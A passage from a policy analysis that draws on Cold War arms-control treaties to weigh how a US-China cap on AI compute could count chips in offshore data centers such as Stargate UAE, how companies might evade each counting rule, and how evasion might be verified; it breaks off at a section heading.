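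The Washington treaty's capital ship quotas lasted until the treaty ended, but competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but did not limit in number. In the London treaty of 1930, the powers agreed not to use their rights to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text at NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and the three largest also limited their cruiser tonnage. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty and its freeze on bases expired two years later.

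### SALT and the American aircraft in Europe

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. Soviet negotiators wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, as Russian Life (2007) recounts. That definition included American "forward-based systems", which were bombers based in Europe or on aircraft carriers. It left out Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States.

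The Americans wanted to limit only weapons of intercontinental range. They argued that their aircraft in Europe were there to defend allies, who faced Soviet medium-range weapons. The State Department's account, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, attributes part of the difficulty of equating the two forces to geography, since America's allies were overseas and the Soviet Union's were nearby.

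The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers for five years and did not mention the aircraft. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, reports that this left the Soviet Union with 2,348 launchers and the United States with 1,710, and treats the uncounted bombers and forward-based systems as offsetting the difference. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines and the United States up to 710 on 44 (*Interim Agreement Between the United States of America*, 1972).

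Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov gave Moscow's explanation for that gap. He said the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The United States had 41 of the submarines and 656 of the launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies built more, he said, the Soviet Union could build correspondingly more. He added that the higher Soviet limit only partly made up for the imbalance, and that later talks should address closing American submarine bases abroad.

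The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected this reasoning a week later, and each man repeated his position on the day of the signing. The Soviet Union could therefore describe its higher number as compensation for allied submarines and foreign bases, while the United States could deny that it was. Since the treaty contained only the numbers, the two governments didn't need to agree on the reason for them.

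### What Moscow got at Vladivostok

The next agreement was harder to settle this way because Congress wanted equal totals. In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed 2,400 strategic launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,000 for the United States. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79*, a declassified American history, records that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted compensation for forward-based systems and for British and French nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, replied that he couldn't accept such a gap without an American advantage in something else. The next day Brezhnev raised the American figure to 2,200 and agreed that it would cover only American launchers.

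President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok that November and asked for equal totals. According to the transcript in Ford Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974), Gromyko answered that Soviet leaders would also face questions at home about American bases in Europe, the fleet in the Mediterranean, and British and French weapons. Brezhnev pointed out that French missiles could reach the Soviet Union but not the United States. Ford replied that he understood the two sides had already set aside forward-based systems. He then offered, "most reluctantly", to give up the American submarine base at Rota, Spain, in 1984.

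Brezhnev accepted equal totals of 2,400 launchers. The next day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he asked how the promise about Rota would work, and Kissinger said Ford would give him a letter when the two leaders signed the treaty. The letter would state that the United States did not intend to use the base for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983. The written summary the governments agreed on in December, the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*, contains the equal totals but nothing about Rota, forward-based systems or allies.

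The United States gave up little by this concession in the end. It withdrew its missile submarines from Rota in 1979 under a 1976 treaty with Spain, which took no part in SALT. The withdrawal came more than four years before the date Ford had offered Moscow.

The American history counts the dropped demand on forward-based systems as a significant Soviet concession. The two sides then argued for years over the Soviet Backfire bomber, which didn't fit their categories, and the United States eventually gave way. A study written during the talks and posted online decades later, Croker (2012), concluded that Washington had already conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber and would find that very hard to reverse. In June 1979 Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a written promise not to increase the Backfire's production rate. He separately confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30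 a year, according to the record in Federation of American Scientists (1979). Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of the Soviet statement's commitments.

Each side therefore kept an awkward weapon out of the totals, so leaving the aircraft uncounted was not simply an American victory. A comparable deal on compute might exclude American chips in the Gulf and chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, with a side letter limiting each. Such a deal would be easier to sign than one that required a common definition, but a later government could repudiate it much more easily. Kissinger made a similar point at Vladivostok, warning Brezhnev that a presidential letter might not bind Ford's successor.

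### Which American forces abroad SALT did count

The details of SALT II weigh against treating the exclusion of the aircraft in Europe as a precedent for excluding American data centers abroad. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project, lists the American B-52 and B-1 and two Soviet types among the heavy bombers. A B-52 counted whether it was in Britain or North Dakota, and a missile submarine counted whether it sailed from Spain, Scotland or South Carolina.

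The negotiators left out the other aircraft because they were a different class of weapon, with a shorter range. They mattered to Moscow only because they were close to Soviet territory. A B200 in Abu Dhabi, however, is the same chip as one in Texas and can train the same model. The B-52 is therefore the better comparison, and it supports counting American-owned chips wherever they are.

The old American argument about allied defense might still support excluding some Gulf compute from the US count. If Microsoft's chips in the UAE run software for Emirati hospitals and banks, Washington could say that they serve a local purpose and have little effect on the balance with China. That would be hard to say of a cluster that OpenAI uses to train its next model. The argument depends on what the chips do, so anyone relying on it would have to show how customers use them.

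SALT II never entered into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway, but Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The treaty excluded forward-based systems, but the dispute over them continued. A joint statement at the signing allowed each side to raise any issue in later talks, and by the mid-1980s Moscow was again proposing to count all nuclear weapons able to strike the other's territory. Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* notes that this would have added American missiles in Europe and carrier aircraft to the US total.

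### The non-circumvention clause

In Article XII of SALT II, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner", but the article did not define circumvention. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (Ford Library, November 1975) had listed separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer, but the final treaty kept only the vaguer promise on non-circumvention.

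America's allies still worried about the clause. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* says they feared in December 1977 that the agreement would stop the United States from sharing cruise missile technology with them. In March 1979 the WEU Council (1979), representing a group of West European governments, noted that SALT II was a bilateral agreement. After the signing, Washington told NATO that the clause would not affect existing cooperation with allies or stop them from modernizing their forces. In 1980 the United States agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles.

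A separate protocol to SALT II banned the deployment of longer-range cruise missiles on land until the end of 1981. In December 1979 NATO decided to base 464 American missiles of this type in Europe, along with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the first arrived in 1983. Moscow accused the United States of circumventing SALT II, but Washington replied that the treaty didn't limit these weapons.

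A compute cap with the same clause would be open to the same dispute. If the cap covered chips on American territory and American companies then built another gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, Beijing would call it circumvention through another state. Washington would answer that the cap doesn't cover the UAE and that cooperation with G42 began before the signing. Article XII supports both readings. The clause would be more useful with a definition and a numerical threshold, such as a rule that any offshore site above a certain size counts if its owner or main user is American.

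### START and the ban on foreign bases

A simpler way to deal with forces abroad is to prohibit them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying missile defenses outside their own territory or transferring them to other states. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 barred them from basing intercontinental missiles, missile submarines or heavy bombers outside their national territory. Submarines could still visit foreign ports, and bombers could operate abroad temporarily if the owner notified the other side. Both still counted toward the owner's total while abroad.

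The rule met an old Soviet demand, and the United States had to give up little to accept it. American missile submarines had left Rota and were about to leave Holy Loch in Scotland, their last European base. The United States might have resisted the same ban in 1972, when those bases let its submarines spend more time within range of their targets.

Britain buys its submarine missiles from the United States, so the parties to START agreed that the treaty's article against conflicting international obligations would not apply to patterns of cooperation with other states that existed at signing. New START, the successor treaty of 2010, repeated the ban on foreign basing, prohibited transfers to third parties and kept the exception for existing cooperation. The Trident missiles on British submarines never counted toward the American limits, even though they come from a pool that Britain shares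 with the US Navy.

The collapse of the Soviet Union tested the territorial rule by leaving Soviet strategic weapons in four countries at the end of 1991. A protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992 made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to START, and the last three promised to give up nuclear weapons. By late 1996 those three had returned the warheads to Russia. The problem had arisen because the weapons stayed in place while the state around them changed. G42 could create the reverse problem if it became an American company while its chips stayed in Abu Dhabi, because the owner's nationality would change but the state hosting the chips would not.

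START ran its full term, until December 2009. New START held for about a decade, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Vladimir Putin said then that any return to the treaty would have to take British and French weapons into account. Gromyko had made the same complaint in 1974. New START expired on February 5, 2026.

A foreign-basing ban on AI chips would be easy to write and would greatly narrow the counting question. It would also forbid Stargate UAE, if Oracle owned part of it, and every American cloud region abroad, including those in Dublin and Singapore. American negotiators would therefore probably be more interested in the exception for existing cooperation than in the ban itself. An exception only for chips installed at signing would shrink as those chips wore out. One for "patterns of cooperation" could cover the whole UAE deal,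 including gigawatts of capacity that G42 has not yet built and every later generation of chips.

### Bloc totals and territorial ceilings in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in November 1990, counted tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, including 20,000 tanks each, and allowed no single country more than 13,300 tanks. An American tank in Germany counted toward NATO's limit, but one in Texas didn't because it was outside the treaty's area.

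NATO gained more from equal totals, since the Warsaw Pact started with far more equipment and had to destroy most of the weapons that were eliminated. But the treaty covered only territory west of the Urals, and before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the mountains. It also reassigned three army divisions to the navy and argued that their equipment no longer counted. NATO governments objected, and ratification stalled until June 1991, when Moscow agreed to count the divisions' equipment and to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals.

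A cap that counts compute by location could be evaded in the same ways. Moving a tank division out of the counted area takes trains and months, whereas a company can send its next order of chips to a different country. Reclassifying a cluster as a commercial cloud would be even easier than reclassifying soldiers as sailors.

The bloc totals also depended on the blocs staying intact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and three of its former members joined NATO in 1999. That November, the parties signed an adapted treaty with two kinds of limits. A national ceiling covered the equipment a country owned anywhere in the treaty's area, while a territorial ceiling covered the tanks, armored vehicles and artillery on a country's soil, whoever owned them.

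Germany, for example, could own 3,444 tanks, and its territory could hold 4,704, including foreign ones. If Germany kept its full national allowance at home, there was room for 1,260 foreign tanks. An American tank in Bavaria would count against both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. Russia gained some protection against a concentration of NATO equipment in a new member state, and host states gained a rule that foreign forces needed their consent to be there.

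The adapted treaty, which had the most careful rule for counting forces abroad, never took effect because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023, after which the NATO parties suspended it too. The double count looks workable, since the parties already exchanged data on where their equipment was, but nobody has tried it.

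### Soviet inspectors at American bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Because the limit was zero, nobody had to decide whose total a missile counted toward. *Beyond Parity*, a history of Europe's part in SALT, traces the negotiations back to the Carter years and argues that NATO allies began to shape American arms control policy themselves during that time.

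The American missiles were in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, none of which was a party to the treaty. Three days after the signing, the five countries made a separate agreement with the United States allowing Soviet inspections on their territory. Each also exchanged notes with Moscow. East Germany and Czechoslovakia accepted American inspections of Soviet missile sites in the same way. Inspections continued until 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2019.

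The 1987 agreement shows that a host state can accept inspections without joining the main treaty or accepting a limit on its own forces. But the five governments had good reasons to agree, since they wanted the treaty and the missiles were leaving. Their consent therefore doesn't show whether a Gulf government would let Chinese inspectors into a data center that it wants to keep.

West Germany also owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover them, but the United States refused to negotiate over an ally's missiles. In August 1987, Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by offering to dismantle them once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. Stargate UAE would have a similar structure if G42 owned the chips and OpenAI used them. The German precedent suggests that a promise from the host state may be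 easier to get than agreement on which side's total should include such a system. However, Kohl was giving up old missiles, while the UAE would be limiting an industry on which much of its economic plan depends.

### Which rules would work for chips

The treaty rules would give very different results if applied to the full Abu Dhabi campus. The table uses the central estimate of 5.75 million H100-equivalents and the ownership split in the 2025 draft, in which American companies would have 4.6 million and G42 the other 1.15 million.

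| Rule borrowed from | Added to the US total | Treatment of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The British Empire's single quota | 5.75 million | None left over |
| SALT's heavy bombers | 4.6 million | G42's chips do not count |
| SALT's forward-based aircraft | 0 | The whole campus is outside the cap |
| START's ban on foreign bases | 0 | American companies may not own chips there; G42 may |
| The adapted treaty on conventional forces | 4.6 million | All 5.75 million also count toward a UAE territorial ceiling |

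These rules all depend on knowing whose weapon it is. That was usually clear, because governments owned the weapons and their own forces operated them. Britain's Tridents and Germany's Pershings were exceptions with mixed control, and negotiators left both out of the American total. Mixed control is normal in data centers. Copying the treaties' ownership rule without defining ownership would therefore leave out some of the largest sites, including Stargate UAE if G42 owns all its chips.

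None of the treaties counted weapons by user, because missiles are not rented out to customers as chips are. For a negotiator who wants to count the chips OpenAI rents toward the US cap, the November 2026 rule on remote access is a better model than anything from the Cold War.

The case for territorial limits is also different for chips, because they can be used from far away. Europeans cared how many tanks stood near a border because tanks have to be close to their targets to fight. A chip in Abu Dhabi poses no particular danger to Abu Dhabi's neighbors, and an American developer can use it from San Francisco. A territorial ceiling for the UAE would still be useful because inspectors could check the number of chips on a site without reading leases or tracing shareholders. They could then use owners' records to divide that number between countries. If the countries' shares didn't add up to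 the total, somebody would have to explain the difference.

Compensation is the hardest part to apply to compute. Semenov claimed a right to more submarines if America's allies built more, and the Soviet Union had the shipyards to build them. Under a similar clause for compute, a fully built Stargate UAE, with 2 million H100-equivalents, would entitle China to 2 million more, which exceeds the 1.8 million it probably owned at the end of 2025. But a higher ceiling does little for a country that cannot make or buy enough chips to reach it, so Washington would probably have to sell Beijing chips to compensate it for leaving the Gulf out of the cap.

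## Analysis of incentives: how each counting rule could be evaded, and whether evasion could be detected

A binding cap would make uncounted chips more valuable than counted ones. Once American companies reached the limit at home, they would look for arrangements that gave them more compute without adding to the US total. The US government would benefit from the extra compute, so it might not try very hard to stop them, and the Chinese government would have the same reason to be lenient with Chinese companies. Most of these arrangements would be legal unless the agreement banned them, and companies already use several for ordinary commercial reasons.

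### One hall in the Gulf under equal caps

Suppose the cap allows each country 10 million H100-equivalents and both are at the limit. An American company retires 1 million at home and installs 1 million new ones in the UAE for its own use. If the UAE chips count, American companies have 9 million at home and 1 million abroad. If they don't, other American companies can install another 1 million at home, and the effective US total, meaning all the compute that American companies can use, rises to 11 million.

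| Counting rule | What the company does | Counted US total | Effective US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | Builds the hall in the UAE | 10 million | 11 million |
| By owner | Keeps the chips in its own name | 10 million | 10 million |
| By owner | Sells them to an Emirati company and leases them back | 10 million | 11 million |
| By operator | Runs the hall itself | 10 million | 10 million |
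| By operator | Hires an Emirati operating company | 10 million | 11 million |
| By user | Rents openly | 10 million | 10 million |
| By user | Rents through an intermediary that nobody traces | 10 million | 11 million |

Each rule can miss the same 1 million, but evading each one takes different steps. A count by location misses it as soon as the data hall abroad opens. The company also needs a new contract to escape a count by owner or operator. Only a count by user normally requires the company to hide something.

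### The cost of building abroad

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), gives the best public estimate of what a foreign site costs a company. It models a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over 12 years, including construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue. Time matters most, with a year's delay costing an American site about $543 million (roughly 5.5% of its $10 billion value), compared with $441 million for a doubling of its electricity price.

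Before the war with Iran, projects in the UAE took about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. The UAE ranked first, with a site there worth about 3.5% more than an American one. This advantage is small, so without a cap many companies would still build in the United States for other reasons.

The war probably reversed the UAE's advantage over the United States. If the conflict delays construction by six months and raises insurance and shipping costs moderately, a site in the UAE is worth 1.7% less than one in the United States. With a year's delay and higher costs, it is worth 7.8% less, and the UAE falls to sixth place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that there is little good data on the war's effects.

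A cap would change the comparison, because a company at its limit could not build in the United States until the limit rose. The 7.8% penalty is about $780 million, roughly the cost of a 16-month delay to an American site in the model. A company that expected the cap to delay it longer than that would do better in the UAE even in the worse war scenario. The cap would also make compute scarcer and presumably more expensive, and in the model a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value.

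The 1 million H100-equivalents in the example would need about 450 to 770 megawatts at the ratios Epoch AI uses for Stargate UAE, so the hall is as large as roughly five to eight of the modeled sites. If losses grow in proportion to size, each year of waiting would cost the hall's owner $2.4 billion to $4.2 billion.

The figures are rough because the model relies on public data about an industry that keeps most of its numbers private. The paper puts more weight on the trends than on any single result, and it considers 100 megawatts too small for training the most advanced models. But the gap between a 7.8% penalty and not building is so wide that the conclusion holds even if the figures are far off.

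Companies would mostly redirect new orders, because moving installed chips is expensive. A 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so spending three months packing and reinstalling the chips would lose close to $600 million in revenue. A new hall approved on the day of the signing would take almost two years to start up and about another year to reach full capacity. Most of the early evasion would therefore use halls already under construction, such as Stargate UAE.

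### Counting by location: nothing to hide

Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that, even without a cap, some people in Washington worried that American companies would build more and more of their AI data centers in the Gulf. By contrast, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States must expand its "aggregate compute capacity" through partnerships overseas to stay ahead of China. If the administration shares that view, it would have little reason to discourage companies from building data centers abroad, which a territorial cap permits.

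If compute is counted by location, detecting evasion hardly matters, because Beijing already knows from press reports about overseas sites such as the Abu Dhabi campus. Inspectors would check for hidden chips in Ohio or Guizhou while capacity grew openly in other countries. Counting by location is the easiest rule to verify, but that is a poor reason to choose it if the parties want to limit what each country's companies can do.

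Even location can be ambiguous. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law for "data embassies", which EnterpriseAM describes as data centers in one country that are under another's jurisdiction. The 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, may not cover them, so each would need its own bilateral agreement. An American data embassy near Riyadh would be on Saudi soil but at least partly under American law. The treaty should say that physical location determines how a data center is counted, or companies will argue for whichever interpretation excludes their chips.

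### Counting by owner: sell the chips and lease them back

An American company can evade a rule that counts chips by owner by selling its chips to an Emirati company and leasing them back for their useful life, without moving them. Airlines often do this with aircraft, mainly to free up cash. The American company loses some security, because the new owner might refuse to renew the lease or might obey an order from its own government, but a long contract with heavy penalties would remove much of that risk.

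If the rule sets a percentage of ownership, companies will keep their stakes just below it. The Commerce Department tried such a threshold in September 2025, when it extended restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least half of. A Federal Register (2025) notice then suspended the change until November 9, 2026. Under a compute cap with a 50% threshold, an American company could own 49% of a venture and rent all of the venture's chips.

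A better definition would treat a company as the owner of chips if it has the right to use them for most of their working life. American accounting rules already address this problem by requiring companies to put most leases longer than 12 months on their balance sheets. But a contract for cloud services often isn't a lease under those rules, especially if the supplier can swap one machine for another, and companies would learn to write their contracts that way.

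A chip registry is the obvious way to detect evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a register of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, though it predicts that the initial count will be hard because millions of chips are already in use. Public records already cover ownership fairly well. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced most AI chips to named companies, but its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of them.

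A registry would correctly list the Emirati buyer as the owner but wouldn't identify the American lessee. To find the lessee, inspectors would have to read leases, loan agreements and buy-back options in two countries. The verification literature offers little help with this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of these studies, concentrates on AI models, data and code, and says that it doesn't necessarily cover rules on the ownership structures of AI companies. Tax authorities probably know more about the problem than AI researchers do.

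### Counting by operator: hire a local company

Chinese companies already operate some US companies' clouds in China. Foreign companies can't run public clouds there on their own, so 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure service and Sinnet operates Amazon's Beijing region. Both clouds would count as Chinese if the cap counted compute toward the operator's home country.

A Gulf government could produce the same result without meaning to help anyone evade a cap, because it can require cloud companies to work with local partners. If OpenAI and Oracle transferred operation of Stargate UAE to Core42, G42's cloud company, up to 2 million H100-equivalents would no longer count toward the US total, even though OpenAI would still be using the same machines.

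Inspectors could try to identify the company that really controls the site from evidence such as who holds the administrator passwords, who decides which jobs run first, and who could shut the chips down. Interviews and whistleblower programs, which Baker and colleagues consider relatively simple and well precedented, might reveal some of this, but their success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. The staff of an Emirati operating company may also have nothing to report, since they really would run the building, but under procedures written by the US firm.

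### Counting by user: intermediaries and shared clouds

Counting by user comes closest to a cap's presumed purpose, because it follows the companies that build and run the models, but it also requires the most information. An American developer could rent chips through an Emirati reseller, or license its model to a local company that would be counted as the user while serving the developer's customers. It could also let its leases lapse just before the count and renew them a week later. The treaty could address lapsed leases by averaging use over a year, measured in chip-hours.

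Shared clouds would cause disputes even among honest companies. For example, a cloud region in Abu Dhabi might have 400,000 H100-equivalents, with American developers using half the chip-hours over a year, local customers using 30% and 20% going unsold. The American share would be 200,000 if idle chips were not counted, but 280,000 if they were counted as the usage of the American cloud company that owns them. If idle chips were not counted, a company could hold a large reserve abroad and switch it on in a crisis, so the sensible default is to count them toward the owner's share.

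Cloud companies would have to supply most of the evidence. Some of it should already exist, because the US conditions for selling H200s to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), require the recipient to run "rigorous" identity checks on customers and keep unauthorized users out. But those checks are meant to catch forbidden customers, and an American developer in the UAE isn't one. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would require providers to identify their customers.

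The record on intermediaries isn't encouraging. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, in 2024. They suspected that foreign companies were diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it. The US government took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, even though it had legal power over the chips and a strong motive to act. Chinese inspectors trying to trace an American company through an Emirati reseller would have neither that power nor a friendly host government.

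Checks on workloads could help where contracts mislead. A company would declare what it ran on a cluster, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the job on a secure computer that both sides trust to check that the results match. They could also compare the declared work with the site's power use or network traffic. These checks would establish what ran, and access to the model should make it easier to tell whose work it was. Baker and colleagues warn that many of these tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent, and declarations of use contain the secrets companies guard most closely, such as model weights and training code.

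### The same example with a Chinese company in Malaysia

If a Chinese company retires 1 million H100-equivalents at home and rents 1 million in Malaysia, with the same limits of 10 million each, the result depends on who owns and runs the Malaysian data center. The table shows how much compute each country's companies can use if both countries use their full allowances and nobody hides anything.

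| Counting rule | Malaysian owner and operator | American owner and operator |
|---|---|---|
| By location | China 11 million, US 10 million | China 11 million, US 10 million |
| By owner | China 11 million, US 10 million | China 11 million, US 9 million |
| By operator | China 11 million, US 10 million | China 11 million, US 9 million |
| By user | China 10 million, US 10 million | China 10 million, US 10 million |

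A Chinese company that rents a data hall in Malaysia gains what the American company gained in the Gulf, and it doesn't need to sell and lease back because it was renting from the start. If an American company owns the hall, counting by owner is worse for the United States than counting by location, because chips that a Chinese company uses take up part of the American allowance. American cloud companies would then have to decide whether a Chinese customer was worth that share of the allowance, and the US government would surely want a say in the decision.

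The two loopholes look the same size when the caps are equal. If China's limit were 2 million instead, the extra 1 million would raise its effective total by half, while the same amount in the Gulf would raise the American total by a tenth. The same amount of offshore compute therefore matters more to the side with the lower limit.

Rhodium Group estimates how much such rentals could affect the American lead over China. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the hyperscalers, and the lead falls from a peak of 7:1 in 2027 to between 3:1 and 5:1 by 2030. In the other, Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, which doubles the 2027 lead from 6:1 to 12:1. The second estimate combines three measures, so the limits on remote access account for only part of the change.

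Rhodium Group measures the US lead by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It therefore counts US compute by location and Chinese compute by user. That may suit a study of export controls, but a cap with those definitions would close the loophole for Chinese companies using data centers in Malaysia and leave one open for US companies with data centers in the Gulf.

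Only the United States can use export licenses to cut off chips to the other side's data centers abroad, so China would have to rely on the agreement to stop US firms from evading the cap through data centers in the Gulf.

### When the host state stays outside the agreement

A host country that hasn't signed the agreement doesn't have to allow either side to inspect its data centers. Baker and colleagues note that such a state could misuse its compute or rent it to one of the parties. They suggest keeping chips in cooperative states through export controls, building agreement through dialogue and, if necessary, applying pressure. Only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the draft treaty of November 2025, would restrict the parties' access to clouds in states outside the agreement.

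If a cap made compute scarce in the United States and China, a country outside the cap could charge both of them more to use its data centers, and a Gulf state with ties to both might rent to each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the possible leverage of a large host country, or a bloc of them, to OPEC's leverage in oil. A host would want something in return for giving up this advantage, probably guaranteed chip supplies or a generous compute allowance of its own.

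If a host country doesn't join the agreement, the parties could regulate their own companies instead. Washington could forbid American companies to own, run or rent compute in any data center that doesn't admit inspectors, and Beijing could do the same for Chinese companies. Data center operators would then have a commercial reason to ask the host government for permission to admit inspectors, since they would lose most of their largest customers if it refused. These rules wouldn't bind Emirati companies that serve only Emiratis, but those companies hardly affect the balance between the two parties.

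Deciding in advance who must report a violation would also help. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and host governments should normally spot a violation before an international inspector does, so failing to report it would be evidence of complicity. If the host government were absent, only the cloud company would have that duty.

### An exemption for chips that only run models

Negotiators might exempt chips that only run finished models, reasoning that a chatbot serving Emirati hospitals doesn't help anyone build a more powerful system. Companies would then have an incentive to describe their data centers abroad as inference sites. According to Converge Digest, the main purposes planned for Stargate UAE include fast inference and scientific research. The inference label might be accurate when a company applies it, but the same chips can train a model the following week.

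Restricting the links between chips is one way to hold companies to the description. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would need physical access to install and watch the links, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

This works because training moves far more data between chips than inference does. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each correction to a parameter takes 2 bytes. One full exchange of corrections is then 2 trillion bytes, which takes about 4.4 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second. At that rate, 10,000 exchanges take about five years. Inference that sends out 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at 4 bytes each, needs only about 3 megabits per second,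 less than a hundredth of the link's capacity.

If a new training method needed only a hundredth as much communication, the five years would shrink to 18 days, and the study names advances in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks, is another gap, because much of its compute goes into running the model to produce attempts, which are text and fit easily through a slow link. An "inference" hall in Abu Dhabi could generate attempts for a model whose parameters are updated only in Texas.

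An exemption would therefore need hardware limits, inspections and a ceiling on its size. Without them, it would probably become the largest loophole, since most commercial cloud work could qualify.

### What access each method needs

The verification studies make very different assumptions about access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political will among the major powers, like the American response to the September 11 attacks but worldwide, and opponents who would spend billions of dollars on cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. Those omissions matter a great deal in the Gulf, where sovereignty may be the main obstacle.

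| Method | What it can establish | Access it needs | Main limit offshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large data center exists | None | Can't identify the owner or user |
| Aerial images | More detail of the exterior | Permission to fly over | The host can refuse |
| Power records | A heavy, constant electrical load | The local utility's cooperation | Smelters and cryptocurrency mines look similar |
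| Chip registry | Declared owners and locations | Reports from companies | Names the legal owner, who may be a stand-in |
| Inspections and cameras | The number of chips, and whether any leave | Entry to the site | Needs the host's consent |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | Secure chips, but no entry | At least two years away |
| Workload checks | What the chips did | Sensors or secure chips on site, and company data | Largely untested |

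No method in the table identifies the owner, operator and user together. To determine whether a data hall in Abu Dhabi was American, an inspector would also need the company's contracts.

Commentary on the November 2025 draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It estimates that the parties could locate large data centers within days or weeks, but would need longer to gather scattered chips into monitored sites. It describes secret projects with undeclared chips as a significant challenge, and proposes addressing them through intelligence work and challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit suspicious undeclared sites. A host country outside the agreement could refuse such an inspection.

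### Chinese inspectors beside an air base

Chinese inspectors who went to Stargate UAE to count chips might learn something about flights, radio signals or air defenses at nearby Al Dhafra Air Base. The Pentagon, which has troops at the base, would object, and the UAE, whose air force also uses it, probably would too.

Inspectors have visited military sites before, but those who visited American missile bases in Europe in the 1980s were there to inspect the bases themselves. Here the United States would accept a risk to an air base so that inspectors could visit a commercial building next door. Escorted routes, a ban on personal electronics and fixed visiting hours would reduce the risk. So would using inspectors from a third country whom both sides trusted, though finding them might take a while.

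Other methods need fewer visits. Sealed cameras could watch the doors and racks after a single inspection. Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, though this may reveal only a general area. Today's chips probably aren't secure enough for this, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it seem to be elsewhere. A separate secure processor added to existing chips might be ready sooner than redesigned chips, perhaps after one to two years of development and another year of production.

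Even declaring the site's address could be sensitive. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* lists the exact location as not public, and Iran has threatened to attack the data center. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use declarations of ownership to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same danger.

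If the UAE or the Pentagon refused all visits, the parties could count the site as holding as many chips as it plausibly could. A 200-megawatt hall might contain 253,000 H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI estimates for the first phase, but would be counted as 440,000 at the higher ratio of 2,200 per megawatt. The difference would give the American companies there a reason to press for some form of inspection.

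### Dispersed and underground halls

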